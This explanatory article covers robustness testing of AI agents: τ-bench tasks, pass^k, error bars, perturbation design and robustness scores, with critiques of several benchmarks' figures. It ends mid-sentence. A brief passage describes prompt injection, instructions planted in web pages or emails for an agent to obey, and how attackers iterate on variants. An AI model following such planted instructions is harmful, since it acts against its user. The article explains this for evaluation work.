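# Measuring how robust AI agents are to changed inputs, and when two models are tied

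## What a robustness test of an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a web search, and reading the results. A robustness test measures how much of the agent's success survives when a tester changes the wording of the request, the tools or the surroundings and leaves the job itself the same. Researchers usually publish the outcome as a score with a margin of error, so two neighbouring rows on a leaderboard might look like this:

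| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| B | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

A reader can't tell from the rows whether Model A is more robust or whether the two models are tied and A had luckier runs. The rows don't show whether the number counts successes on the original tasks or on the changed ones, and the "±" has at least three meanings in current papers.

### One task, two wordings

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, using a second language model to play the customer. In one retail task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has just received an order and wants to exchange its mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and its smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. Shop policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent has to find out every item he wants to exchange before making the call.

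In a successful attempt, the agent finds the customer's account by name and postcode. It opens the order, checks that the status is "delivered", and searches the catalogue for the two replacements. It lists the details, gets an explicit yes from the customer, and makes one exchange call for both items. A program then compares the final database with the only correct end state and, because they match, gives the attempt a score of 1.

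Each such attempt is a run, and the full ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the program that gives the model context and tools and controls when work continues. Yao and colleagues' harness cut each run off after 30 actions. The harness can change the score a great deal, so a leaderboard row that names only the model is incomplete. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two harnesses on the same 500 software problems, and it solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other.

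Suppose a tester rewords Yusuf's opening message: "hi, order W2378156, keyboard isnt clicky, need one that is. oh and the thermostat has to work w/ google home". This invented message imitates the rewordings in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for which a language model rewrote task instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The request still includes both items, and the correct end state is the same. The rewording is therefore a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to a task's instructions, context, tools or environment that keeps the goal the same and the task solvable. A run on the original task is a clean run, and a run on the changed version is a perturbed run.

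In this imagined perturbed run, the agent handles the keyboard first. It finds a clicky one, gets confirmation, and calls the exchange tool for that item alone. The call succeeds and changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Because the tool accepts only delivered orders, it returns an error when the agent tries to exchange the thermostat. Yusuf keeps the wrong thermostat, and the run scores 0.

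Yao and colleagues recorded this failure in a run where GPT-4o exchanged one item but not the other. The request had its original wording, and no other input had been changed. A failed run on a reworded request is therefore weak evidence that the rewording caused the failure, since the agent might have failed anyway.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

When a task needs only one response from a model, a tester can change the question and compare the answers to the two versions. According to *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), most earlier robustness studies worked this way and treated the model as a fixed mapping from text to response. But an agent's actions alter what it observes later. In the exchange task, the agent's own earlier call produced the error message that made the run fail.

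Bjarnason and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop. At step *k*, the model receives a context containing everything so far and produces a response (text, reasoning or a tool call). The environment then returns a result, and both the response and the result become part of the context for step *k* + 1. Any difference at the second step becomes part of the input to every later step.

Across 60,000 trajectories, Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, without any perturbation, often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and went on to different solution strategies. Runs differed even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model pick the most likely token every time, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still vary from run to run.

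An AI agent's runs already vary when its inputs stay the same, and a perturbation adds another source of variation. Many perturbations do no harm because the agent can recover, for example by repeating a failed search. It can't recover as easily from a mistaken exchange call that has gone through. In a trajectory collapse, one such early error leads to more errors until the agent stops making progress.

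### Capability, consistency and robustness

Discussions of reliable agents often confuse three properties. Capability is how often the agent succeeds. Consistency is how similar its repeated runs are when nothing has changed. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its success rate from clean runs to perturbed ones.

The usual measure of capability is pass@1, the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over tasks. If three of four clean runs of the exchange task succeed, the estimated pass@1 for that task is 0.75.

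For customer service Yao and colleagues wanted something stricter, and they introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the probability that all of *k* runs on the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. With *n* runs and *c* successes on a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Four runs form six pairs. Three of those pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Of the four possible triples one is all successes, which gives a pass^3 of 0.25, and pass^4 is 0 because one run failed. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Here pass@2 is 1, since no pair contains two failures.

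These measures can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one harness. Given five attempts per task, the model solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times.

Two invented agents show why pass@1 cannot stand in for consistency. Each attempts two tasks four times.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
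|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

An operator can send the second task to a person and leave the first to the steady agent, but can't plan this way with the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same refund on two, which is unfair to customers and may be a legal problem. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same study, compares such an agent to a coworker who is right today and wrong tomorrow about the same thing.

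Pass^k is not a pure measure of consistency either, because an agent that fails every run is perfectly consistent but scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues instead take the success rate *p* on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. The result is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one that it solves half the time, so the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0. With few runs, the formula overstates the consistency of an agent whose true success rate is one half. Such an agent scores 1/*K* on average over *K* runs, or 0.2 with the five runs per task that the study used.

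Measuring robustness requires perturbed runs as well as clean ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean versions, but on the perturbed versions Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max 36.4. A leaderboard of clean scores would not have shown this gap. Each figure comes from only 25 underlying tasks, so the exact match in clean scores is partly luck.

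In single runs, an inconsistent agent can look like one that isn't robust. For example, an agent might solve the exchange task three times in four, whatever the wording. If a tester runs it once with the original wording and once with a perturbed version, it will succeed on the first and fail on the second about 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25), even though the rewording had no effect. Only repeated runs, or a great many tasks, can distinguish inconsistency from sensitivity to wording.

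The properties also overlap somewhat. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words things differently on every run, so even a "clean" run contains some natural rewording. Yao and colleagues count the ability to handle this rewording as part of what pass^k measures. Another benchmark might keep the user's words fixed and count the same variation as a test of robustness.

### Ordinary trouble and deliberate attacks

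The perturbations in these tests imitate unintended problems, such as a hasty message, a renamed field, a tool that times out or an outdated policy document. Rabanser and colleagues limit their study to natural variation and incidental faults, and explicitly exclude attacks.

Attacks are a separate subject with their own tests. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Xu and colleagues point to AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, as the test for injections in the data an agent's tools return.

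The same edit can appear in a test of ordinary robustness or a test of resistance to attack. For example, a false tool description may come from a careless update or from a saboteur. The two tests differ in how the tester picks the change. Someone who samples ordinary rewordings can estimate how often an agent will fail on everyday traffic. An attacker tries variants until one works and then keeps using it, so a high score on ordinary changes does not establish any limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

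### What the "±" can mean

*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, treats an evaluation as an experiment and its score as a noisy estimate of the quantity researchers care about. Two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. A mild example of this variation appears in the original τ-bench results, where GPT-4o solved 61.2% of retail tasks in the main experiment, which used at least three runs per task, and 65.2% in a sample with one run per task.

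The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value that endless repetition of the measurement would give. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. That share is not the probability that one particular published interval contains the true value. When errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

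A standard deviation describes the spread of individual results and, unlike the standard error of their average, does not shrink as results accumulate. Bjarnason and colleagues report 31.4% ± 1.0% for DeepSWE-preview in their own harness. The 1.0 is the standard deviation over ten complete evaluations, which ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard error of the ten-run average is 1.0 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.3 points. Rabanser and colleagues draw their error bars at one standard error.

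For model A at the top of the leaderboard, the choice changes the picture considerably:

| If "± 0.03" is | the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is roughly |
|---|---|
| a standard deviation over ten complete evaluations | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| one standard error | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| the half-width of a 95% interval | 0.59 to 0.65 |

The narrowest interval reflects only random variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, and leaves out variation from which tasks the benchmark's designers happened to include. A checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it captures. Many results have no error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which set out the statistics for language-model tests, found them "noticeably absent" from traditional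 question-and-answer evaluations.

None of the three readings settles whether A beats B, because that takes a standard error on the difference between them.

### From tasks to a decision

A complete test goes through six steps.

1. Build the perturbations, starting from tasks that work. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to τ-bench, warns that the original still contains unsolvable tasks even after revision. A task that no agent can solve scores 0 in both versions and reveals nothing about robustness.
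2. Score clean and perturbed runs with the same harness and the same grader, several times per task where the budget allows.
3. Inspect the trajectories. When Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed runs, they traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which were no fault of the agent. For the genuine failures, *ToolRobustBench* (2026) locates the earliest point at which a tool call went wrong, such as the choice of tool or the values that the agent filled in.
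4. Estimate the uncertainty of each score, and state what kind of variation the estimate covers.
5. Compare the models task by task on the same tasks, which statisticians call a paired comparison. The outcome may be a statistical tie, a difference that the data cannot distinguish from zero. A tie does not prove that the models are equal.
6. Decide, with the use in mind. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, and still be unacceptable on its own.

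## Building perturbed versions of a task

To perturb a task, a tester has to decide what to change, what to keep fixed, and how strong to make the change. A poor choice on any of these can make a robust agent look fragile or hide a weakness.

### What to change

Xu and colleagues start from four sources of information that an agent reads as it works. These are the user's request, the procedures that govern the job, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool contract (the names, arguments and descriptions of the tools). Each source can go wrong in three ways: it can lack something the agent needs, bury it in redundant material, or state something incorrect. Crossing the four targets with the three types gives twelve families of perturbation, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with edits to one coding task:

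| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Leaves out how long the cache should keep data | Adds an earlier request about deployment | Names the "release" branch instead of "main" |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Put "merge before test" for "test before merge" |
| Carried-over context | Lacks the earlier error trace | Includes talk about an unrelated repository | Attributes a setting to the wrong module |
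| Tool contract | Hides a required argument | Lists duplicate names for one operation | Lists "search-code" when the server has "search_code" |

The same grid applies to Yusuf's exchange from τ-bench. A tester could delete the Google Home requirement from his request, leave last year's exchange policy beside the current one, add an old conversation about a different order, or misspell the exchange tool's name in the agent's tool list. Each edit changes only one source, so a drop in success indicates where the agent is weak.

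Some tasks lack one or more of the four sources. APEX-Agents, for instance, has no conversation history, so Xu and colleagues had a language model invent a plausible earlier conversation and then damage it. If the clean run has no earlier conversation, the comparison combines the effect of adding a conversation with the effect of damaging it.

The grid covers what an agent learns about its tools before it calls them, but not what happens when a call goes wrong. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues) models failed calls using 30 software tools whose calls succeed 80% of the time. The rest fail in one of five ways: invalid input, failed operation, timeout, calculation error or overflow. A tool can also return a malformed or false reply, which is often harder for an agent to notice than an outright error.

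Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton combine several kinds of change in one protocol. They use five paraphrases of each task's instructions, inject faults with probability 0.2, and make medium-intensity format changes.

### What must stay fixed

Xu and colleagues use a second language model, which takes no part in writing the edits, to check that each edit keeps the goal the same and the task solvable. This verifier applies four checks, and any edit that fails one is regenerated.

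1. Only the declared target has changed. If a tester rewords Yusuf's request and also trims the shop policy, nobody can tell which change caused a failure.
2. The goal is the same. Numbers, dates, names and the expected answer must all survive the edit.
3. At least one path still leads to the right outcome.
4. The task still runs, and the grader still fits it.

One edit in the table above appears to fail the second check. When the request names the "release" branch, an agent that changes "release" has done what the user asked. Requiring a change on "main" would mark that correct action as wrong, while accepting "release" would mean scoring a different task. The edit would be fair only if something else in the task showed that the user meant "main". Xu and colleagues set stricter rules for their generator. In a user's request, they limit incorrect edits to noise such as typos, changed capitalisation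 and natural self-corrections.

Removing information needs more care, because deleting a necessary fact can make the task impossible. Without the Google Home requirement, Yusuf's agent knows that he wants another thermostat but not which one. An agent that couldn't ask questions would have to guess. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can answer questions, so an agent that asks can still solve the edited task.

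If a benchmark has no such customer, the tester has to add one. Xu and colleagues attach a note to each task that is missing information, and a simulated user supplies the missing fact if the agent asks for it. In one of their finance tasks, the agent must calculate the value an acquisition adds. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings, the target costs 4.5 times earnings, and the target earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. An agent that ignores the gap and multiplies 4.5 by 466 gets $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

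The correct answer is still $5,871.6 million, and the agent can reach it by asking for the missing multiple. It can also find the number in a slide deck among the task's files, where it appears twice. A grader that checks only the final answer will credit either route. Tests with missing information therefore measure whether an agent notices a gap and acts on it, which is a different skill from understanding a task despite a typo.

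The grader can cause false failures too. For example, a grader that compares the agent's tool calls with a recorded list will fail an agent that retries after a timeout or stops to ask a question, even if the agent finishes the job correctly. Xu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the original graders unchanged and choosing benchmarks whose graders check the final answer or the final state of the environment.

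A verifier model can be wrong about whether a perturbed task is solvable. A worked solution, or one successful run by any agent, is stronger evidence. But a tester who discards every perturbed task that no agent solved will discard some valid, hard tasks, and the agents' scores will be higher than they should be.

### Noisy users and faulty tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories of perturbation from logs of conversations between users and agents. It lists five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise, and gives examples in which a traveller wants to know how many suitcases a reservation allows.

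A noisy user may leave out that the question concerns a reservation, or suggest that the limit is either one or three. Other versions repeat the question, drift to meals and aisle seats, or probe for a way to take an extra case without paying. On the tool side, the correct reply describes an economy booking with one bag. The noisy replies are:

- an error message that the service is unavailable;
- a record that breaks off before the end;
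- a false record of a first-class booking with three bags;
- a record with the right number and a misleading note that passengers can often bring extra bags free;
- a correct record padded with time stamps and log numbers.

To produce this noise at scale, Wang and colleagues use a language model as a generator *G*. They leave the model itself alone and revise only its instructions, *θ*, looking for the version that solves

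maximise the loss of performance of *A* on *G*(*x*; *θ*), subject to *G*(*x*; *θ*) being solvable,

where *x* is the original task and *A* is a fixed reference agent, for which they name o3 as an example. They then freeze the instructions and use them for every model in the test.

This procedure has the advantage that no model faces noise tailored to its own weaknesses. But the search favours harmful noise, as an attacker would, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

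The suitcase examples also show why the solvability constraint matters. If the reservation tool wrongly reports three bags and nothing contradicts it, even a perfect agent will give the traveller the wrong number. The task is solvable only if a second call or another record shows the correct number. An error message is likewise fair only if the service eventually recovers or the agent can get the record another way.

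Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. The tasks came from τ²-Bench (a successor to τ-bench), from VitaBench, which includes delivery and in-store services, and from two sets of search questions that require facts from several documents. They sampled a quarter of the tasks from each conversational scenario, took 500 instances from the search sets, and ran each task four times. The search questions involve no user, so they received tool noise only. Averages over the 25 rows of the main results look like this:

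| Benchmark | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VitaBench | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Search | 0.36 | 0.29 | none |

Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 20.8% and conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can often repair a muddled sentence from its knowledge of language, but can't deduce the contents of a database it has no other way to read. The τ²-Bench results fit this explanation well. In VitaBench, though, the two kinds of noise caused almost equal losses, so which kind does more harm depends on the tasks.

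Their claim about reasoning has weaker support. They report that models with extended reasoning were less robust in most scenarios because these models tended to treat noise as meaningful and build an argument around it. But in the main results, the reasoning group lost less of its clean success under tool noise in both conversational benchmarks, 31% against 38% for the other group in τ²-Bench and 20% against 26% in VitaBench. The reasoning group lost more only in search, 22% against 18%. The two groups contain partly different models, so these results don't show that reasoning protects an agent either.

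The results for each kind of noise need even more caution. Wang and colleagues name failed tool calls as the most harmful tool noise and conflicting instructions as the most harmful user noise, but in their retail results, ambiguous instructions lowered every model's score more than conflicting ones did. Some numbers also repeat in ways that look more like a reporting error than a finding. In the airline results, each model's score under boundary probing is identical to its clean score, and in one search table, three different models have identical rows.

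In all four model families examined most closely, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise near the start or the end. A separate analysis measured the model's uncertainty at each step of 50 trajectories. User noise raised uncertainty at the first step, and tool noise raised it from the middle onwards.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter definition of success, which counts a run only if its outcome is correct and an evaluator model finds every step valid. This excludes lucky successes, but it makes the score depend on the evaluator's judgement.

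### How strong the change should be

A tester has to choose perturbations of intermediate strength to tell two agents apart. If they are too mild, every agent stays near its clean score, and if they are too severe, every agent fails. A single published setting isn't enough to determine the right strength.

If each tool call fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one fault in a run of *n* calls is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 49% for three calls and 89% for ten, so the same fault rate is much harsher on long tasks. It is also harsher on an agent that makes many small queries than on one that gets the same facts in a few.

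The harness can also hide faults from the agent. If it retries a failed call up to twice before reporting the failure to the agent, the agent sees a fault only when all three attempts fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. In a ten-call run, the chance that the agent sees any fault drops from 89% to about 8%. Agents would then score almost the same with and without faults, and a reader might conclude that they handle faults well even though they rarely encountered any.

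The size of an edit does not reliably predict how much harm it does. When Xu and colleagues altered tools for Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description reduced successes by a net four in 19 cases, while removing a tool reduced them by one in 19. The counts are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

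Redundant text also varies in how much it distracts. *Are Tools All We Need?*, which describes itself as a stress test with distracting context, separates general background on a topic from facts about a similar entity that a model could confuse with the right one. In Yusuf's case, a paragraph about the history of mechanical keyboards would be a mild distraction. Details of a second order with another thermostat in it would be much more likely to mislead the agent.

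 The gradations in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) also include hedges such as "reportedly", which cast doubt on a fact without changing it.

Any comparison between two kinds of edit must first account for how strong the edits are. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared edits to meaning-bearing words (paraphrases and synonyms) with edits to presentation (reordering, changed spacing or capitals, and irrelevant distractors). All five kinds should preserve the correct answer, and a language model filtered out variants that changed the question.

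They ran ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that draw on several documents, using two harnesses. For each kind of edit, they measured how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. This rate includes answers that changed from wrong to right, so it is not an error rate. Across 68 cells, most of them a combination of model, benchmark and harness, meaning-bearing edits changed the answer 18.9 percentage points more often than presentation edits.

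That comparison did not control for the severity of the edits. Zhang and Guo measured severity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to the length of the text. Paraphrases averaged 0.48 and format changes 0.08. To match severity, they sorted the variants in each cell into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers of both classes from each bin. The gap rose slightly, to 19.7 points, and was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Three other measures of severity gave gaps of 19 to 21 points, so the amount of changed text does not explain the result.

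The headline fared worse in other checks:

- Qwen models had written the edits and judged the results, and two of the ten tested models were also from the Qwen family. Without the Qwen cells the gap fell to 11.1 points, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 cells left out.
- A judge from another family reviewed 1,486 decisions and agreed with the first only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With the second judge, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells, little better than a coin toss.
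- On an eleventh model that Zhang and Guo had held back, with 200 questions per cell, the gap averaged 1.1 points in the four cells where they expected it and 0.4 points in the other two.

Capable agents may be somewhat more sensitive to changes in words that carry meaning, but a deployer has no reason to expect a 20-point gap.

### Who writes the edits, and what counts as clean

The drop after removing the Qwen cells suggests that the model used to write the perturbations can affect which agents look fragile. Agents from the same family might look more robust because its writing style is easier for them to process, or they might look more fragile, which would fit the larger gap in the Qwen cells.

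Zhang and Guo tested this by swapping the generator in eight cells. Rankings of the cells by gap correlated at 0.71 between a small and a larger Qwen generator, but at only 0.14 between the small Qwen and MiMo, a model from another family. Eight cells are too few to estimate either correlation well, but the results still cast doubt on a ranking based on one generator.

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to select the edits and also tested it as an agent. Any advantage for the DeepSeek family was not uniform, since the related DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest relative loss on APEX-Agents. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) avoids this overlap by using a model that was not under test to write three rewordings of each template in advance. Storing the rewordings lets every agent receive exactly the same text. Repeating the test with a generator from a second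 family would show whether the ranking stays the same.

The same study shows how rewording a request can expose a weakness outside the model. Its harness included a program that matched each request to a step of the task. When the program matched a reworded request incorrectly, it could report an unfinished step as already done, and the agent would then skip that step. The run failed, but a different model in the same harness might have failed the same way.

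The choice of clean version can change the result just as much. Ao and colleagues wrote four sets of instructions for each of their 5,040 tasks. The first gives only the essential information, and the second adds a prompt to reason step by step. The third gives a detailed plan, calculated to give the best chance of success with unreliable tools. The fourth has flaws such as steps in the wrong order, wrong parameters, missing steps or a gradual drift in meaning.

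| Model | Essential information only | Best plan | Flawed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.3% | 60.1% | 20.0% |

Ao and colleagues compare the flawed instructions with the best plan and find that success fell by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 40.1 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Compared with giving only the essential information, the flawed instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's success by 11.7 points and lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's by 34.3, so whether they harmed GPT-4o-mini depends on the baseline. An operator who already supplies detailed plans needs the first comparison, while one deciding whether to supply a plan that may contain mistakes needs the second.

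## Turning the results into a robustness score

A test gives each agent a clean success rate *C* on the original tasks and a perturbed success rate *P* on the changed versions. Researchers combine the two in several ways, and the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A falls from 80% to 70% and agent B from 40% to 32%.

| Score | Formula | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
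| Perturbed accuracy | *P* | 70% | 32% | A |
| Absolute drop | *C* − *P* | 10 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative loss | 100(*C* − *P*)/*C* | 12.5% | 20% | A |
| Capped ratio | min(*P*/*C*, 1) | 0.875 | 0.80 | A |

Perturbed accuracy is the success rate under poor conditions. Out of 1,000 perturbed requests, A completes 700 and B completes 320, so an operator who expects such conditions should choose A. But the score mixes skill with robustness. In Xu and colleagues' tests on APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.2 under perturbation and Kimi-K3 scored 39.0, although Claude Opus 5 had lost 12.8 points and Kimi-K3 only 1.0.

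The absolute drop counts extra failures, which come to 100 per 1,000 requests for A and 80 for B. It suits an operator for whom every failure is about equally bad, for example because an employee has to finish the job by hand. But an agent that solves 5% of the clean tasks can never lose more than 5 points, so a weak model can look robust just because it solves few tasks to begin with. Xu and colleagues divide the drop by *C* to correct for this.

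Dividing the drop by the clean score reverses some of the results on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks in realistic software applications. Qwen3.8-Max fell from 12.0 to 7.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 32.0 to 24.1. Qwen3.8-Max lost fewer points (4.9 against 7.9) but a larger share of its clean score (41% against 25%). The choice of formula also changes which benchmark shows the larger loss. Across ten models, the average drop was 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The 26.4% is the relative loss in the ten models' average score. Averaging their ten separate relative losses gives a higher figure, 29.9%, because the weakest models lost the largest shares.

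Dividing by *C* is not neutral either. A's failure rate rises by 50%, from 20% to 30%, while B's rises by 13%, from 60% to 68%. B therefore looks more robust when measured by the relative growth in failures. When two agents have very different clean scores, no single formula can settle which is more robust, and the choice has to depend on the consequences of a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use the capped ratio. They calculate it separately for tool faults, for format changes in the environment and for reworded prompts, and take the average:

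robustness = (*R*_fault + *R*_env + *R*_prompt) / 3, where each *R* = min(*P*/*C*, 1).

Below the cap, the ratio holds the same information as the relative loss: a ratio of 0.875 is a loss of 12.5%.

All of these scores measure a net change. If an agent solves half the tasks in each condition, its ratio is 1, even if it solves entirely different tasks in each. With single runs, it would be worse to take only the tasks that the agent solved in a clean run and count how many it solved again after the perturbation, because an inconsistent agent would fail some of those tasks the second time by chance.

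### Where the ratio misleads

When *C* is small, one task can change a ratio greatly. Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12.0 on Toolathlon corresponds to three solved tasks out of 25. If its perturbed score had stayed the same, its relative loss would have been 56% with one more clean success and 11% with one fewer, instead of 41%. For GPT-5.6-Sol on APEX-Agents, where the clean score was 85.5, the loss would stay between 1% and 10% with one more or one fewer clean success.

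A weak agent can also have a high ratio. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public leaderboard for the study, gives a robustness of 0.95 both to an agent with 79.0% accuracy and to one with 27.9%. An agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.92. These ratios are correct, since each agent keeps most of the success it had, but a buyer could misread 0.92 as meaning that the agent usually works.

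The average also doesn't show which kind of perturbation lowers an agent's score most. On the same leaderboard, the prompt ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96, but the prompt ratio makes up only a third of the robustness score. If two agents differ by 0.20 in handling reworded prompts and have the same other two ratios, their published robustness scores differ by less than 0.07.

Eight of the 15 agents have a fault ratio of 1.00, but automatic retries may have hidden most of the faults from them. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the program that injects faults retries each selected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, an agent saw a fault on only about 2.1% of its calls and had a 19% chance of seeing at least one in ten calls. In the accompanying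 text, however, the agent makes the retries.

The cap also biases the score downward. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on an agent, so the true ratio is 1. The measured ratio will still vary by chance, falling above 1 about half the time and below 1 the other half. The cap lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the expected score is less than 1.

The size of this bias follows from the bell curve. Let *s* be the standard error of the uncapped ratio, which takes some care to estimate because *P* and *C* both contain error. Results that fall below 1 do so by 0.8*s* on average, and they make up half of all results, so

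expected capped ratio ≈ 1 − 0.4*s*

for an unaffected agent. (The exact factor is 1/√(2π), or 0.399.) With *s* = 0.10 such an agent scores 0.96 on average, and with *s* = 0.02 it scores 0.99. A larger test therefore makes the same agent look more robust. The bias shrinks quickly for agents that do lose something. When the true ratio is one standard error below 1, the cap lowers the expected score by 0.08*s*, and at two standard errors by less than 0.01*s*.

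Averaging three capped ratios does not remove the bias. If all three have the same standard error *s*, each falls short by 0.4*s* on average, and so does their mean. The ratios also share one clean score, so a lucky set of clean runs lowers all three. Publishing the uncapped ratio avoids the bias from capping and lets readers see when a perturbation seems to have helped.

### A surface instead of a single number

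Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, keeps the test conditions apart by treating reliability as a function of three variables:

*R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) = pass^*k*, averaged over tasks, with rewording strength *ε* and fault level *λ*.

One of the travel tasks illustrates each variable. A user asks the agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for Bob. The database lists one flight at 500 and another at 300. A program checks only whether the final state contains a confirmed reservation for Bob on the cheaper flight, not the steps the agent took.

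The first variable, *k*, is the number of runs that must all succeed, so at *k* = 2 the agent has to book the right flight twice. A larger *k* magnifies any loss. If an agent's success rate on every task falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss is 11% at *k* = 1. At *k* = 4, its chance of succeeding on every run falls from 0.66 to 0.41, a loss of 38%. Two robustness ratios are therefore comparable only if they use the same *k*.

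The second variable, *ε*, sets how heavily the tester changes the request. At 0.1 the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the constraints. At 0.2 the tester also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct a mistake partway through, such as a wrong date. Gupta also defined a level of 0.3 but did not test it. The values rank the levels, but the experiment does not show that 0.2 is twice as hard as 0.1.

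The third variable, *λ*, sets how often tools fail. At *λ* = 0.2, the settings make 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. Half of those faults are timeouts or rate limits, which return an error. The rest are incomplete replies, changed data formats and stale data, which an agent may not recognise as faults.

A surface can show whether two kinds of changes make each other's effects worse. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its success rate when requests are reworded and 90% when tools fail. If the effects are independent, it should keep about 81% when both happen together. A much lower result would mean that the agent can handle a reworded request or a failing tool but not both at once, which separate tests would not reveal.

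Gupta's experiment covers only a small part of this surface. It used 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It ran two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on these tasks in two harness designs. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. Testing three values of *ε* and two of *λ*, with two runs of each combination, took 480 runs per model. A further 320 runs tested individual types of fault.

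Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at *ε* = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each percentage covers 160 runs, so Gemini's successes fell from 155 to 141. The percentages combine both harnesses and both fault levels, so even the original-wording figures include runs with faulty tools.

The evidence for an interaction between rewording and faults is much weaker. Gupta's plot of the surface shows a pass^2 of 96.88% with no stress and 84.0% with both kinds. Neither number is possible, because each point is based on at most 40 pairs of runs and its pass^2 can only be a multiple of 2.5%. The reported losses from faults, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, are also identical to the losses from rewording in another table, which suggests that one set was copied or mislabelled.

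Gupta concludes that simpler harnesses hold up better, since ReAct scored 90.0% at *ε* = 0.2 and Reflexion 86.3%. That is a difference of three runs in 80. The ranking of fault types is equally fragile:

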